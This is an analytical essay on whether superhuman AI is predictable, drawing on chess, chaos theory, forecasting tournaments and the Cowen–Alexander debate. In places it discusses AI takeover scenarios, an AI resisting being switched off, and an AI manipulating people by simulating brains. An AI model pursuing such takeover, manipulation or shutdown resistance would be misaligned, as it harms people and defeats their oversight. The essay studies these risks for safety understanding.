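Yudkowsky (2007) treated the unpredictability of superhuman minds as the doctrine of one of three schools of thought, which he called the Event Horizon school, and named Vinge as its advocate. The school's core claim is that smarter-than-human minds will make the future far weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that a person would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do. The example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A person must play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move. The school concludes that the future after such minds arrive is "absolutely unpredictable".

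The other two schools make forecasts. The strong claim of the Accelerating Change school, which includes Kurzweil, is that technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky placed himself in the Intelligence Explosion school, along with Good. Its strong claim is that Good's runaway process is a chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size.

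Yudkowsky thought the modest core claims of the three schools support each other, while their strong claims tend to contradict each other. If the strong Event Horizon claim is true, anyone who extends the past growth of computing power to 2099 is forecasting a world full of minds that nobody can predict. Anyone who predicts the chain reaction is also making a forecast about such minds, since the prediction assumes they will keep improving themselves.

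None of the three strong claims includes extinction. Yudkowsky complained separately about a fourth meaning of "singularity", which he called Apocalyptism, the belief that some unspecified huge thing is going to happen. Its believers feel that this thing will be disastrous and mysterious, but they have no argument that it will be either.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Vinge came to the idea through the difficulty of writing characters cleverer than himself. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned it into a proof. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction, assuming the opposite of the conclusion and deriving something impossible:

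1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

If steps 2 and 3 are true, the conclusion follows. Both need repair.

Step 3 fails when the decisions are easy. Anyone who knows the basic strategy of tic-tac-toe can play it perfectly, so the best a superintelligence could do against them is draw, but that does not make them as smart as the superintelligence. The step works only if the person can match the superintelligence in domains where its extra intelligence matters.

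According to *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. The entry also restricts the principle to prediction "without machine aid", which is relevant to step 2.

### Tools and hindsight

Suppose a programmer has a second copy of a chess program that always chooses the same move in the same position. The programmer runs the copy a minute ahead of the original and predicts every move. By repeating those moves, the programmer could play as well as the program, but only while the copy was running. The programmer and the computer together have the program's skill, but the programmer alone may barely know the rules. Yampolskiy's proof therefore rules out unaided prediction but not prediction with a tool as capable as the program being predicted.

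A copy is less useful for prediction outside a board game. A programmer can give a copy of a chess program the exact position the original will face, but nobody can give a copy of a superhuman AI everything the original will encounter in the world. A copy also can't exist until someone has built the AI, and the unforeseeability claim is about what people can know before then.

A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That is right in principle, but the answer would come too late to be a forecast, as with Sullivan's patient reader. In Foo's (2014) radio story *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard put the machine's speed at 200 million possible moves per second. A person checking one move per second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of that search. The match rules gave each side two hours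 for the first 40 moves, or three minutes per move on average, and reproducing three minutes of search by hand would take over 1,100 years.

Tools can also predict a program's moves without reproducing its whole calculation. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained neural networks on ten million human games annotated with the chess engine Stockfish 16. The networks learned to estimate how highly Stockfish would rate each move, without searching ahead. In smaller-scale tests, a network with nine million parameters picked Stockfish's preferred move in about 63% of positions.

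That sounds close to Stockfish's level, but it isn't. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player with an advantage of D points has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. In a tournament among programs, Stockfish was rated 2711, a fully trained network of the small size 2025, and the largest network 2299. By the formula, the small network could expect about 2% of the points against Stockfish and the largest about 9%. A player can agree with a stronger one on most moves and lose nearly every game through the rest.

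How well a predictor plays also depends on which moves it misses. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) rated several small chess networks that had also learned from Stockfish. One matched Stockfish on 29% of moves and was rated 1078, while another matched it on only 27% but was rated 1186. Overall, though, the networks that predicted better mostly played better, which is the connection Yampolskiy's argument relies on.

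People can learn to predict a superhuman player's moves too, up to a point. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested four grandmasters on hard positions chosen with the help of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. At first the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 0 to 38% of the positions. After studying its choices, they found it in 42 to 58%. So some moves seem unpredictable only because they are unfamiliar. But the grandmasters were studying choices a finished program had already made, in a game where examples are easy to produce and mistakes do no harm.

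Playing as well as Deep Blue would not be enough to predict its exact moves, because equally strong players often prefer different moves. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky (2008) points out that predicting an opponent's exact moves also means predicting its limitations and errors. This makes exact prediction even harder than the Event Horizon argument suggests.

### What "precisely and consistently" allows

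Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" an intelligent system's specific actions, even if we know its final goals. A system is unpredictable in this sense if our predictions will sometimes be wrong, so correctly predicting 99 of a superintelligence's next 100 decisions would not refute the claim that it is unpredictable. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that unpredictability does not rule out better-than-random statistical analysis.

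The paper also cites results that limit prediction for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, but this doesn't prevent anyone from working out what a particular program will do. Yampolskiy also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on processes whose details nobody can compute by a shortcut. They found that some of these processes are still predictable at a coarser level.

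Yampolskiy has therefore proved a version of weak unforeseeability, given the repairs to steps 2 and 3. To conclude that the future is "absolutely unpredictable", the Event Horizon school also needs the premise that someone who can't predict the actions can't predict their result. Chess is a counterexample, because a person can predict that a chess program will win without being able to predict its moves.

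### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

An amateur playing Deep Blue can confidently predict who will win, but not its next move. The more confident people become of a chess program's power, the surer they are of the final result and the less sure they are of the next move. This state of mind is called Vingean uncertainty. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares draw much the same contrast between what they call easy and hard calls.

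In a thought experiment that makes the contrast exact, the amateur assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves in every position. A second player, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. If the amateur gives a rook move a 12% chance, RandomBlue plays it 12% of the time. Yudkowsky first described such a player in 2008, with Kasparov in Deep Blue's place.

The amateur's forecast of the next move is now the same for both opponents, in every position. But the amateur expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue easily. RandomBlue uses the amateur's guesses, so it has no more chess knowledge than the amateur. It plays worse because the amateur always makes the best move they can see, while RandomBlue makes that move only some of the time and occasionally plays one the amateur considered dreadful.

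The amateur's forecasts can still be well calibrated, meaning that things given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. If there are 37 legal moves, the amateur could give each a probability of 1/37 and be perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of them will be played. This forecast accurately reflects the amateur's uncertainty about the next move but gives no information about who is winning.

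### Why the two forecasts can differ

Suppose a guide and a tourist enter a maze with ten forks. The guide knows the way, and the tourist tosses a coin at each fork. A visitor who has never seen the maze watches them, and at every fork gives left and right a 50% chance each, whoever is walking. The visitor still expects the guide to get out, and gives the tourist, who needs ten correct turns in a row, a 1 in 1,024 chance. These beliefs are consistent because the visitor can know that the guide's turns will fit the layout without knowing the layout.

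Chess has no hidden layout. The rules and the pieces are in full view, and the sequence of moves alone determines who has won. In principle, the amateur could calculate an opponent's chance of winning from the forecasts for single moves:

P(opponent wins) = Σ P(move 1) × P(move 2 | move 1) × P(move 3 | moves 1 and 2) × …

The sum covers every possible game that the opponent wins, including the amateur's own moves. If the amateur's forecasts for each move are the same for Deep Blue as for RandomBlue, and the amateur plays the same way against both, the two sums must be equal, so the amateur's beliefs are, strictly speaking, inconsistent.

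A reasoner with unlimited computing power would remove the inconsistency by changing the move forecasts. It could work out which moves win and would expect Deep Blue to find many of them. A RandomBlue built from those forecasts would play much better. The amateur can't do this because there are far too many possible games to work through. They instead predict the result from what they know of Deep Blue's purpose and record. Yudkowsky attributes the inconsistency to human forecasters not being "logically omniscient", meaning that people don't know everything that follows from what they know.

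Vingean uncertainty therefore depends on the observer as well as the machine. *Vingean Agency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Bob, who thinks Alice knows everything he knows and more. Bob can't work out what Alice will do, so he can narrow his expectations only by asking what would serve her goals. If Bob became smarter than Alice, he could predict her actions without having to reason from her goals.

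### When a surprising move is a bad one

The amateur can't tell from surprise alone whether a move is good or bad. A move that the amateur thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue made it, but if Deep Blue made it, the move probably has a strength that the amateur missed.

This is a problem for a rule of thumb in Yampolskiy's paper, which uses the difference in intelligence between an agent and a predictor to estimate how much the agent will surprise the predictor. RandomBlue plays worse than the amateur, but if the amateur's forecasts are well calibrated, RandomBlue makes moves the amateur thought unlikely about as often as Deep Blue does.

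A similar mix-up may have affected the 1997 match. According to *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, Deep Blue's 44th move in the first game puzzled him, and he put it down to superior intelligence. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, told Foo that a bug had made it play a random move. Campbell's theory is that Kasparov then overestimated the computer and resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn. Greengard passed on Kasparov's denial that the move had affected him, and instead blamed a very strong move in the second game. But Greengard also thought Kasparov missed the draw because he couldn't believe the computer would allow one.

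On either account, a player was right about the opponent's general strength but wrong about a particular position. A skilled program will probably win the game as a whole, but its skill is a poor reason to stop checking whether it has made a mistake.

### The size of the gap

Some rough arithmetic shows how far apart the two kinds of forecast can be. Suppose a spectator guesses each of a program's 40 moves with a probability of 0.5, which is generous for an amateur. If the guesses succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting the whole game right is

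0.5^40 ≈ 9 × 10^−13

or less than one in a trillion. Now suppose the program has an advantage of 800 Elo points over its opponent. By the Elo formula, its expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−2)) ≈ 0.99

Even with a 63% chance of guessing each move, which is how often the small network matches Stockfish, the chance of guessing the whole game is only about one in a hundred million.

Some moves in real games are easier to guess than others. *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* recounts an accusation that Vladimir Kramnik used a computer to cheat during the 2006 world championship match. He had matched the engine Fritz 9 on 29 of the last 32 moves of one game, but in 21 of those 32 positions he had no real choice. If 26 of the program's 40 moves are that obvious and each of the other 14 can be guessed with a 50% chance, the chance of guessing them all rises to about 6 in 100,000, which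 is still far lower than the chance of correctly predicting the game's result.

The program's win is easier to predict than its moves partly because "the program wins" covers an immense number of possible games, while an exact list of moves covers only one. Broad predictions are generally safer than detailed ones, whether or not any intelligence is involved. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) objected that a pinball is sure to end up in the hole at the bottom, and asked whether gravity was "really such a genius". Another reader replied that the chances at each bounce are enough to calculate where the ball ends up, but an amateur who knew the chances of each of Kasparov's moves couldn't tell that Kasparov would win without also knowing that he was trying to.

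### What the forecast of a win requires

In the same essay, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. To predict the arrival, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city.

For chess, the corresponding requirements are a known goal, superior skill, and a game too complex for anyone to know the best play. If any is missing, the forecast fails. A champion playing a small child may be trying to lose. RandomBlue lacks the skill. At tic-tac-toe, the weaker player also knows the best play, so even a superhuman player can only draw.

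A system doesn't need a superhuman mind to be predictable in this way. A third reader of the essay pointed out that anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The heating adjusts to the weather to keep the temperature constant. But in a hard enough winter, with a window open, the heating runs all night and the room is still cold. Such forecasts therefore fail if the system is too weak for its circumstances, even if it is aimed at the right temperature.

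We can judge the strength of Deep Blue and Kasparov from the games they played. Superhuman AI has no record of contests with humanity, so the argument that it would be strong has to rest on its definition and on analogies. Even an AI far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking would win only where thinking decides the result. The physical limits Nielsen describes would still apply to it, and in chaotic systems, where tiny errors grow very quickly, even a highly skilled AI may not be able to predict far ahead.

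### Moves nobody has thought of

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or predict precisely what it can and can't do. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable within the game but easy to contain in the wider world, because the novice knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over.

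An agent can be cognitively uncontainable without being smarter than people. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains that an AI less competent than people overall may search possibilities that they find hard to explore, and most anecdotes about programs doing surprising things fit this description.

The strong form of uncontainability applies when an agent knows facts that people don't and can use them in plans that people wouldn't recognise as good even if they saw them. A person in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might understand a plan to run river water over its surfaces. But the same person couldn't tell from a drawing of an air conditioner, with no explanation, that it would work.

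This is a good reply to anyone who argues that humanity is safe because they can't think of a way for an AI to defeat it. The eleventh-century person couldn't think of an air conditioner, yet air conditioners exist. But the reply doesn't show that a way to defeat humanity exists. The same person might also have been baffled by a drawing of a perpetual-motion machine, which can't be built. Unknown physics and unknown weaknesses in human psychology make it harder to set an upper limit on what a superhuman AI could do, but they don't prove that it could do any particular thing.

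### The missing goal

Someone who accepts the argument so far can conclude that a superhuman AI will probably achieve its goals, but they still don't know what those goals are. This is easy to overlook in chess, because everyone knows that the programmers build the goal of winning into the program.

Suppose an AI will achieve its goal, whatever the goal is. If there is a 30% chance that its goal is one whose achievement would kill everyone, and any other goal would kill nobody, the chance of extinction is 30%. Making the AI more intelligent makes it more certain to achieve its goal, good or bad, but doesn't change that figure.

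At the end of his 2008 airport essay, Yudkowsky hoped to gain especially precise knowledge of this abstract kind about "Friendly Artificial Intelligence". If people could make sure that an AI had good goals, they could trust the result without being able to follow its actions. The same reasoning supports a confident forecast of disaster only with the added premise that the AI's goals will be bad.

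Instrumental convergence would fill the gap without requiring anyone to identify the goal. Yampolskiy quotes an illustration in which people find a giant alien machine. They don't know what it is for, but they see superconducting cables and guess that it needs to move electrical power efficiently, since that would help with many purposes. Although the paper is about unpredictability, Yampolskiy makes a very confident prediction by calling instrumental goals universal.

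Strong chess players with very different plans nearly all try to keep their queen, because a queen helps with almost any plan. Yudkowsky would predict that Kasparov won't expose his queen, but he considers this much less reliable than predicting that Kasparov will win. Kasparov might sacrifice the queen for a reason that a weaker player can't see. This suggests that a forecaster who knows a common intermediate aim can predict what an agent will usually value, but not what it will do when something else serves its final goal better.

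The best objection is still Goertzel's, that the thesis may not hold for the goals future systems will have. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* also raises it, along with the weaker possibility that the thesis holds only to a small degree. For example, more computing power would have helped Deep Blue win, and so would an opponent with food poisoning. It pursued neither, because its goal was about board positions and its only actions were chess moves. A system can therefore be superhuman, have a goal and usually reach it without competing with anybody for resources.

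An obvious objection to the chess comparison is that Deep Blue knew nothing about the world outside the board. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists what an AI would need before it would resist being switched off. It would have to know that it is a computer with an off switch, and that being off would make it less likely to achieve its goals. It would also have to choose its actions across many areas by working backwards from those goals. People have strong reasons to build systems with these abilities, because a system that can plan in the real world is more useful than one that can only play chess.

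That reply only partly answers the objection. It gives reason to expect wide-ranging knowledge and planning, but a system could have both and still have goals that are limited in scope, are easy to satisfy, or give weight to the wishes of the people around it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio goes further in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, where he argues that people can train machines to understand and predict the world without the machines developing preferences about how it turns out. If that works, an observer could know that such a machine was far more intelligent than any human and still have no basis for predicting who would win, because the machine would not be trying to win anything.

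## A pinball calculation of the limits of prediction

So far, this report has treated a superhuman machine as something people can't predict. Jeffrey Heninger (2023) asked what such a machine would be unable to predict. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, he calculated how far ahead anyone could predict the path of a bouncing ball.

His argument relies on chaos theory. A chaotic system follows fixed rules, but small differences in its starting state grow exponentially and soon lead to quite different results. Someone who knew the starting state with infinite precision could calculate everything that followed. But every instrument gives only a finite number of digits, and the missing ones soon matter. Weather is the standard example. The physics of air is well known, yet nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day more than about two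 weeks ahead.

### Twelve bounces

Heninger's simplified pinball table is flat and frictionless, with three round disks at the corners of a triangle. The ball bounces between the disks without losing speed, and the player tries to keep it there as long as possible.

Suppose two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance d apart, and hit the same disk of radius R. Because the disk is round, they meet its surface at slightly different angles, and the difference is at least d/R. Each ball bounces off at the angle at which it arrived, which doubles the difference. The balls then cross a gap of at least L to the next disk, and by the time they reach it they are at least this far apart:

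new distance = (2L / R) × d

With the AI Impacts figures of R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the distance grows fivefold with every bounce. An atom is about 10^−10 metres across, so an error of that size grows in 12 bounces to

5^12 × 10^−10 m ≈ 2.4 cm

This is more than the radius of a disk. One ball could hit a disk dead centre while the other missed it completely.

The same formula gives the number of bounces a player can predict before the error reaches 2 cm:

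| Error at the start | Predictable bounces |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a millimetre | about 3 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | about 6 |
| The width of an atom | about 12 |
| A thousandth of the width of an atom | about 16 |

Measuring a thousand times more precisely therefore lets a player predict only about four more bounces. A cleverer player with the same instruments can't predict any further, because the geometry is already simple enough to work out with a ruler and compass.

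Heninger calls atomic precision a limit in principle, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its speed less certain. This overstates the limit for something as heavy as a pinball. For a steel ball of about 80 grams moving at a metre per second, the principle would allow a starting error of roughly 10^−17 metres, small enough to predict about 22 bounces. Atomic precision is still a sensible practical limit, since the ball and the disks are made of atoms in constant motion. The exact number of bounces hardly matters, because at that speed even 22 take only about a second.

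### Low ceilings on skill

Heninger and Aysja Johnson applied the idea to AI risk in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). They use "headroom" for the gap between human ability and the best ability possible. Tic-tac-toe has almost no headroom because people already play it perfectly, while chess has a lot. Planning several bounces ahead in pinball also has little, because nobody can do it well, however intelligent. If most of the skills needed to take over the world were like pinball, a superhuman AI would have less of an advantage over people than its intelligence suggests.

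Heninger and Johnson give an extreme example in which an AI locked in a box makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice in their next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends with tiny factories able to kill everyone. They call this ridiculous because the AI would have to predict something chaotic somewhere along the chain. They admit that they have only heard such stories and never found one in print, and that few people's worries depend on them.

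Their more interesting example is the human brain. Some networks of neurons are chaotic, and small errors in simulating them grow large in less than a second. An AI therefore might not be able to manipulate someone by trying out thousands of sentences on a simulated copy of that person. But as Heninger and Johnson acknowledge, people predict each other's behaviour every day without simulating neurons. Salespeople persuade customers the same way. Even if chaos rules out manipulation by simulating a brain, we don't know how effective other methods could be.

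In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman had already made a broader argument of this kind in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing ...*. They expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but thought its advantage would shrink as plans got longer. A sophisticated weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a rule of thumb, but for a day two months away it does no better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect the same when predicting the futures of companies and countries, which depend on huge numbers of people who are hard to predict.

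Taking over the world would require a very long plan, and the AI's opponents would have AI too. Barak and Edelman compare a firm that has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers to a firm run entirely by AI. The AI chief executive's special strength would be strategies like a queen sacrifice in chess, which makes sense only to someone who has worked through many later moves. Such strategies are the first to fail in an unpredictable world. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI engineers to far outperform human ones, but an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over a human with good AI advisers.

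Barak and Edelman conclude that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer horizons. They cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's cognitive tests, where the average is about 5. Doctors scored 7.4 and economists 7.0, while members of parliament scored 6.4 and mayors 6.2.

This is weak evidence. Chief executives' scores rose with company size, from 5.8 in the smallest firms to 6.7 in the largest, almost the same as the 6.8 for lawyers and judges. If complicated decisions involving many people made intelligence less useful, one might expect scores to fall as companies get larger. Heninger and Johnson also point out that if a chief executive needs both charisma and intelligence, companies will sometimes choose charisma, even though more intelligence would still help. And all these men are within the ordinary human range, so their scores are little evidence about a mind far outside it.

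Heninger and Johnson think Barak and Edelman are probably wrong that people aided by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. People are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable. Chaos may make the AI's advantage smaller than it first appears, but not close to zero.

### Playing well without predicting

Heninger also argued that players who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Many readers of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* accepted his arithmetic but rejected this step. One pointed out that professional players can keep a ball in play for days. Heninger himself had explained how they do it. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and brings it back, avoiding the chaotic part of the table as much as they can.

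The 12-bounce limit applies to a player who launches the ball and then only watches. If the player can instead correct the ball's path to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce, the error grows to only about half a millimetre by the next disk, where the player corrects it again. The error never grows beyond that, so the player can keep the ball between the disks indefinitely, using equipment a million times less precise than an atom-sized error would require. Another of the readers' examples was the fusion reactor, which has to confine a very hot, chaotic gas that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. Its control systems hold the gas in place by responding very quickly, without being especially sophisticated.

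This reply is convincing, but an AI that has to keep correcting its course has to keep acting, and each action gives people a chance to notice and respond. Chaos is therefore a much more serious problem for a takeover that depends on one subtle remark than for one that resembles a military campaign, in which commanders change their plans every day.

An agent can also choose plans that don't depend on chaotic events. In a discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, another of Heninger's posts, a commenter wrote that a machine asked to solve a problem would come up with such plans. Heninger and Johnson suggest that reducing chaos may be an instrumentally convergent goal, since any planner benefits from a more predictable world. They compare this to how planned forests and cities tend to be simpler than unplanned ones. If they are right, chaos could add to the danger, because people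 are among the less predictable things an AI would have to plan around.

An agent can often use statistics where it can't avoid chaos. A casino can't predict where the next roulette ball will land, but on a wheel with a single zero it earns an average of 1/37 of every bet on red, or about 2.7 cents per euro. Over a million one-euro bets, it can expect a profit of about €27,000 and will rarely be off by more than €2,000. This works because the casino takes so many bets. An AI that had only one chance to seize power couldn't rely on averages in the same way.

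Finally, the AI may not need to see far ahead. A commenter on the pinball post wrote that it "doesn't need to beat physics, it just needs to beat humans". A player who can foresee six bounces has a big advantage over one who can foresee three, even though neither can foresee twenty. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* similarly argues that if chaos made it impossible to plan well enough to outdo others, it would have stopped humans too. People came to dominate the other animals without being able to forecast next month's weather. According to that post, what matters is how many predictable patterns humans have yet to discover, and nobody has shown that only a few remain.

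One reader defended Heninger with an example from Go. If an average player starts with enough extra stones, even a perfect opponent will lose, because intelligence can't make up for every material disadvantage. That is true, and it may be a better argument for safety than the one from chaos. Another reader replied that people are trying to give AI systems as many stones as they can.

### Chaos or a gas

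The pinball calculation shows that some things are unpredictable for everyone, but it doesn't show how much of history is like pinball. Joshua Achiam contrasts two views of this in *Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety*, a post on his blog Just Josh. In the first view, the effects of advanced AI are like the systems studied in chaos theory, so small things people do in a short period now will determine whether the future is wonderful or everything is lost. In the second, they are like the systems studied in statistical mechanics, the physics behind Kurzweil's comparison of technology with a gas. On this view, many AI systems develop gradually, sudden shocks mostly cancel out, and the worst catastrophes are unlikely.

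On the first view, it is also enormously important to try to influence the outcome. On the second view, trying makes little difference to the distant future, though a broad trend towards safety research would still help, and people should mainly attend to nearer problems. Achiam puts himself at about 10% the first view and 90% the second, but says that nobody has settled which is right.

People who hold the first view need the future to be sensitive to a few recognisable things, such as whether the first superhuman AI has good goals. They can't mean that the future is literally chaotic. If it depended on present actions the way a pinball's path depends on the position of an atom, nobody could tell which actions would help. People would then be in the position Bostrom described, with no reason to prefer one action to another.

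The second view has a different weakness. Shocks cancel out only if history continues after each of them, and human history would end with extinction. A predictable average also isn't necessarily a good one. If the risk of extinction were a steady 1% per year, nobody could predict the year it would happen, but the chance of it happening within a century would be about 63%. So someone could accept Achiam's comparison with a gas and still expect a catastrophe.

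### AI systems against the best human forecasters

Forecasting tournaments that compare AI systems with skilled humans provide some evidence of how much further ahead machines can predict than people. The humans include superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported the newest comparison on 1 December. A team of ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

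For a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(AI team's probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team's average was −20.03. That is roughly the score it would get if the professionals gave the true outcome a 60% chance and the AI team gave it 49%. By spring 2026 the average was −1.25, and by summer it was −0.26, which corresponds to 60% against 59.8%. The best individual humans still had an edge, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system.

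The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, the accuracy of several AI systems on ForecastBench, a separate test, was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objected that the institute was comparing improving machines with human forecasts collected in 2024. The institute had already acknowledged this problem and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus results, because the humans and machines answered the same questions at the same time.

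These questions cover only the near future. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes 99 shared questions about events between January and May 2026, such as the average price of petrol in April. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers also tend to have the shortest horizons. Taking over a country would require forecasting much further ahead.

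It would also require conditional forecasts, because a planner needs to know what will happen if it takes one action instead of another. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems were significantly worse at such questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but still trailed the best superforecasters. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

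The results so far fit both sides of the dispute about ceilings. AI systems may have caught up with people because neither can get much better, or they may be about to overtake them, as they did in chess. Two findings hint at a ceiling. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 527 human and AI forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that reliably beat the prediction-market prices they started from. But market prices already combine what many skilled people know, so they are hard to beat even if better forecasts are possible. AI has also solved important open problems in mathematics, as *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes, yet has only roughly matched the best people at forecasting. One would expect this if intelligence helps less where the world is chaotic. If AI systems pull well ahead over the next few years, especially on questions about the distant future, Barak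 and Edelman's argument will look much weaker.

### The effect on the two claims

The pinball calculation strengthens the weak unforeseeability claim. Yampolskiy's proof left open the possibility of predicting a superhuman AI with the help of a copy of it. Where the AI's path depends on chaotic events, even a perfect copy would fail to predict it, because tiny differences in their surroundings would soon make the two behave differently. If the AI doesn't know where its plan will have led in a year, people can't find out by asking it, even if it answers honestly.

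The calculation doesn't support strong unforeseeability, because even a pinball with an unpredictable path reliably ends up in the hole at the bottom.

Chaos weakens the extinction claim somewhat, mostly the version that says extinction is nearly certain, which requires that an AI with deadly goals would almost always succeed. In the earlier case, an AI is sure to achieve its goals and has a 30% chance of having deadly ones. If chaos and human resistance reduce its chance of success to 80%, the chance of extinction falls from 30% to 24%. But chaos is no reason to lower the 30% chance of deadly goals, which depends on how people build the AI. Chaos would also limit an AI with good goals, which couldn't foresee all the harm its actions might do.

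## Cowen and Alexander on whether uncertainty is reassuring

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argued against the extinction claim by citing people's poor record of prediction, rather than the limits chaos puts on what a machine could predict. The essay first appeared in March 2023 on his blog, Marginal Revolution. Within days the blogger Scott Alexander replied that Cowen was treating ignorance as a reason to feel safe.

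### Cowen's argument for taking the plunge

Cowen starts by arguing that when printing began, nobody had any real idea of the changes it would bring. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody foresaw the effects of fossil fuels either. Cowen concludes that people can forecast the short-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but that no one is good at forecasting the medium-term or long-term ones. He applies this to everybody, including Yudkowsky and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

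Cowen then suggests why thoughtful people talk themselves into expecting doom. Destroying things is easier than creating them, and much easier to describe. In 1450 someone could have told a plausible story in which printed heresy led to war, but hardly anyone could have described how printing would lead to scientific journals, cheap novels and railway timetables, because that depended on millions of people adapting in ways no one could list beforehand. So he argues that the longer people reason about the future from a blank slate, the more pessimistic they become, whether or not the pessimism is justified.

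Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", by which he means treating every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He considers extinction a distant possibility, like every other future anyone can imagine, and sees no reason to single it out.

Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answers that people can't avoid radical uncertainty by forgoing AI. Americans have had decades of physical safety and slow technological change, and he expects that period to end with or without AI. With AI, he argues, people at least get some benefits, including help against other existential risks. He also wants the United States to keep its lead over China, and he saw no prospect of an international agreement. His advice is to "take the plunge", though he supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

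The point about storytelling deserves more attention than it got in the exchange. Noahpinion's *My thoughts on AI safety* makes a similar one, that people can argue for unforeseen catastrophe from almost any technology. Video games might absorb people so completely that they stop having children, for example. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and then hears persuasive arguments that it would. If such arguments would circulate in 95% of the worlds where AI is deadly, but also in 80% of the worlds where it is harmless, the new estimate should be

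(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 12%

On these made-up numbers, the arguments provide almost no evidence, but learning this only returns the listener's estimate to 10%. Cowen's point can remove the support for a high estimate, but it can't justify a low one.

### The alien starship

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander thought people would probably survive, putting the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, but he objected to inferring safety from uncertainty. He couldn't work out the strongest version of the argument, so he tried three reconstructions.

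The first version of the argument is that things that kill all of humanity are extremely rare, and nobody has a strong enough argument about something so uncertain to justify expecting one, so everyone should stick with the low base rate. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen, and it would be strange to conclude that the ship was therefore harmless. There is no base rate for such ships or for building machines smarter than people.

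The starship is a good answer to anyone who thinks unfamiliar things are safe, but its observers aren't totally ignorant. They know that its builders can cross interstellar space and that humans can't. An unfamiliar lump of rock from another star would worry people much less. The ship is alarming because observers know something about its builders' power and nothing about their intentions, which is a case of weak unforeseeability. To treat AI the same way, people need separate reasons to think that it will be powerful and that its goals may be bad. They also have some advantages over the ship's observers, because they are building the AI themselves and can test it along the way.

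### Rival reference classes

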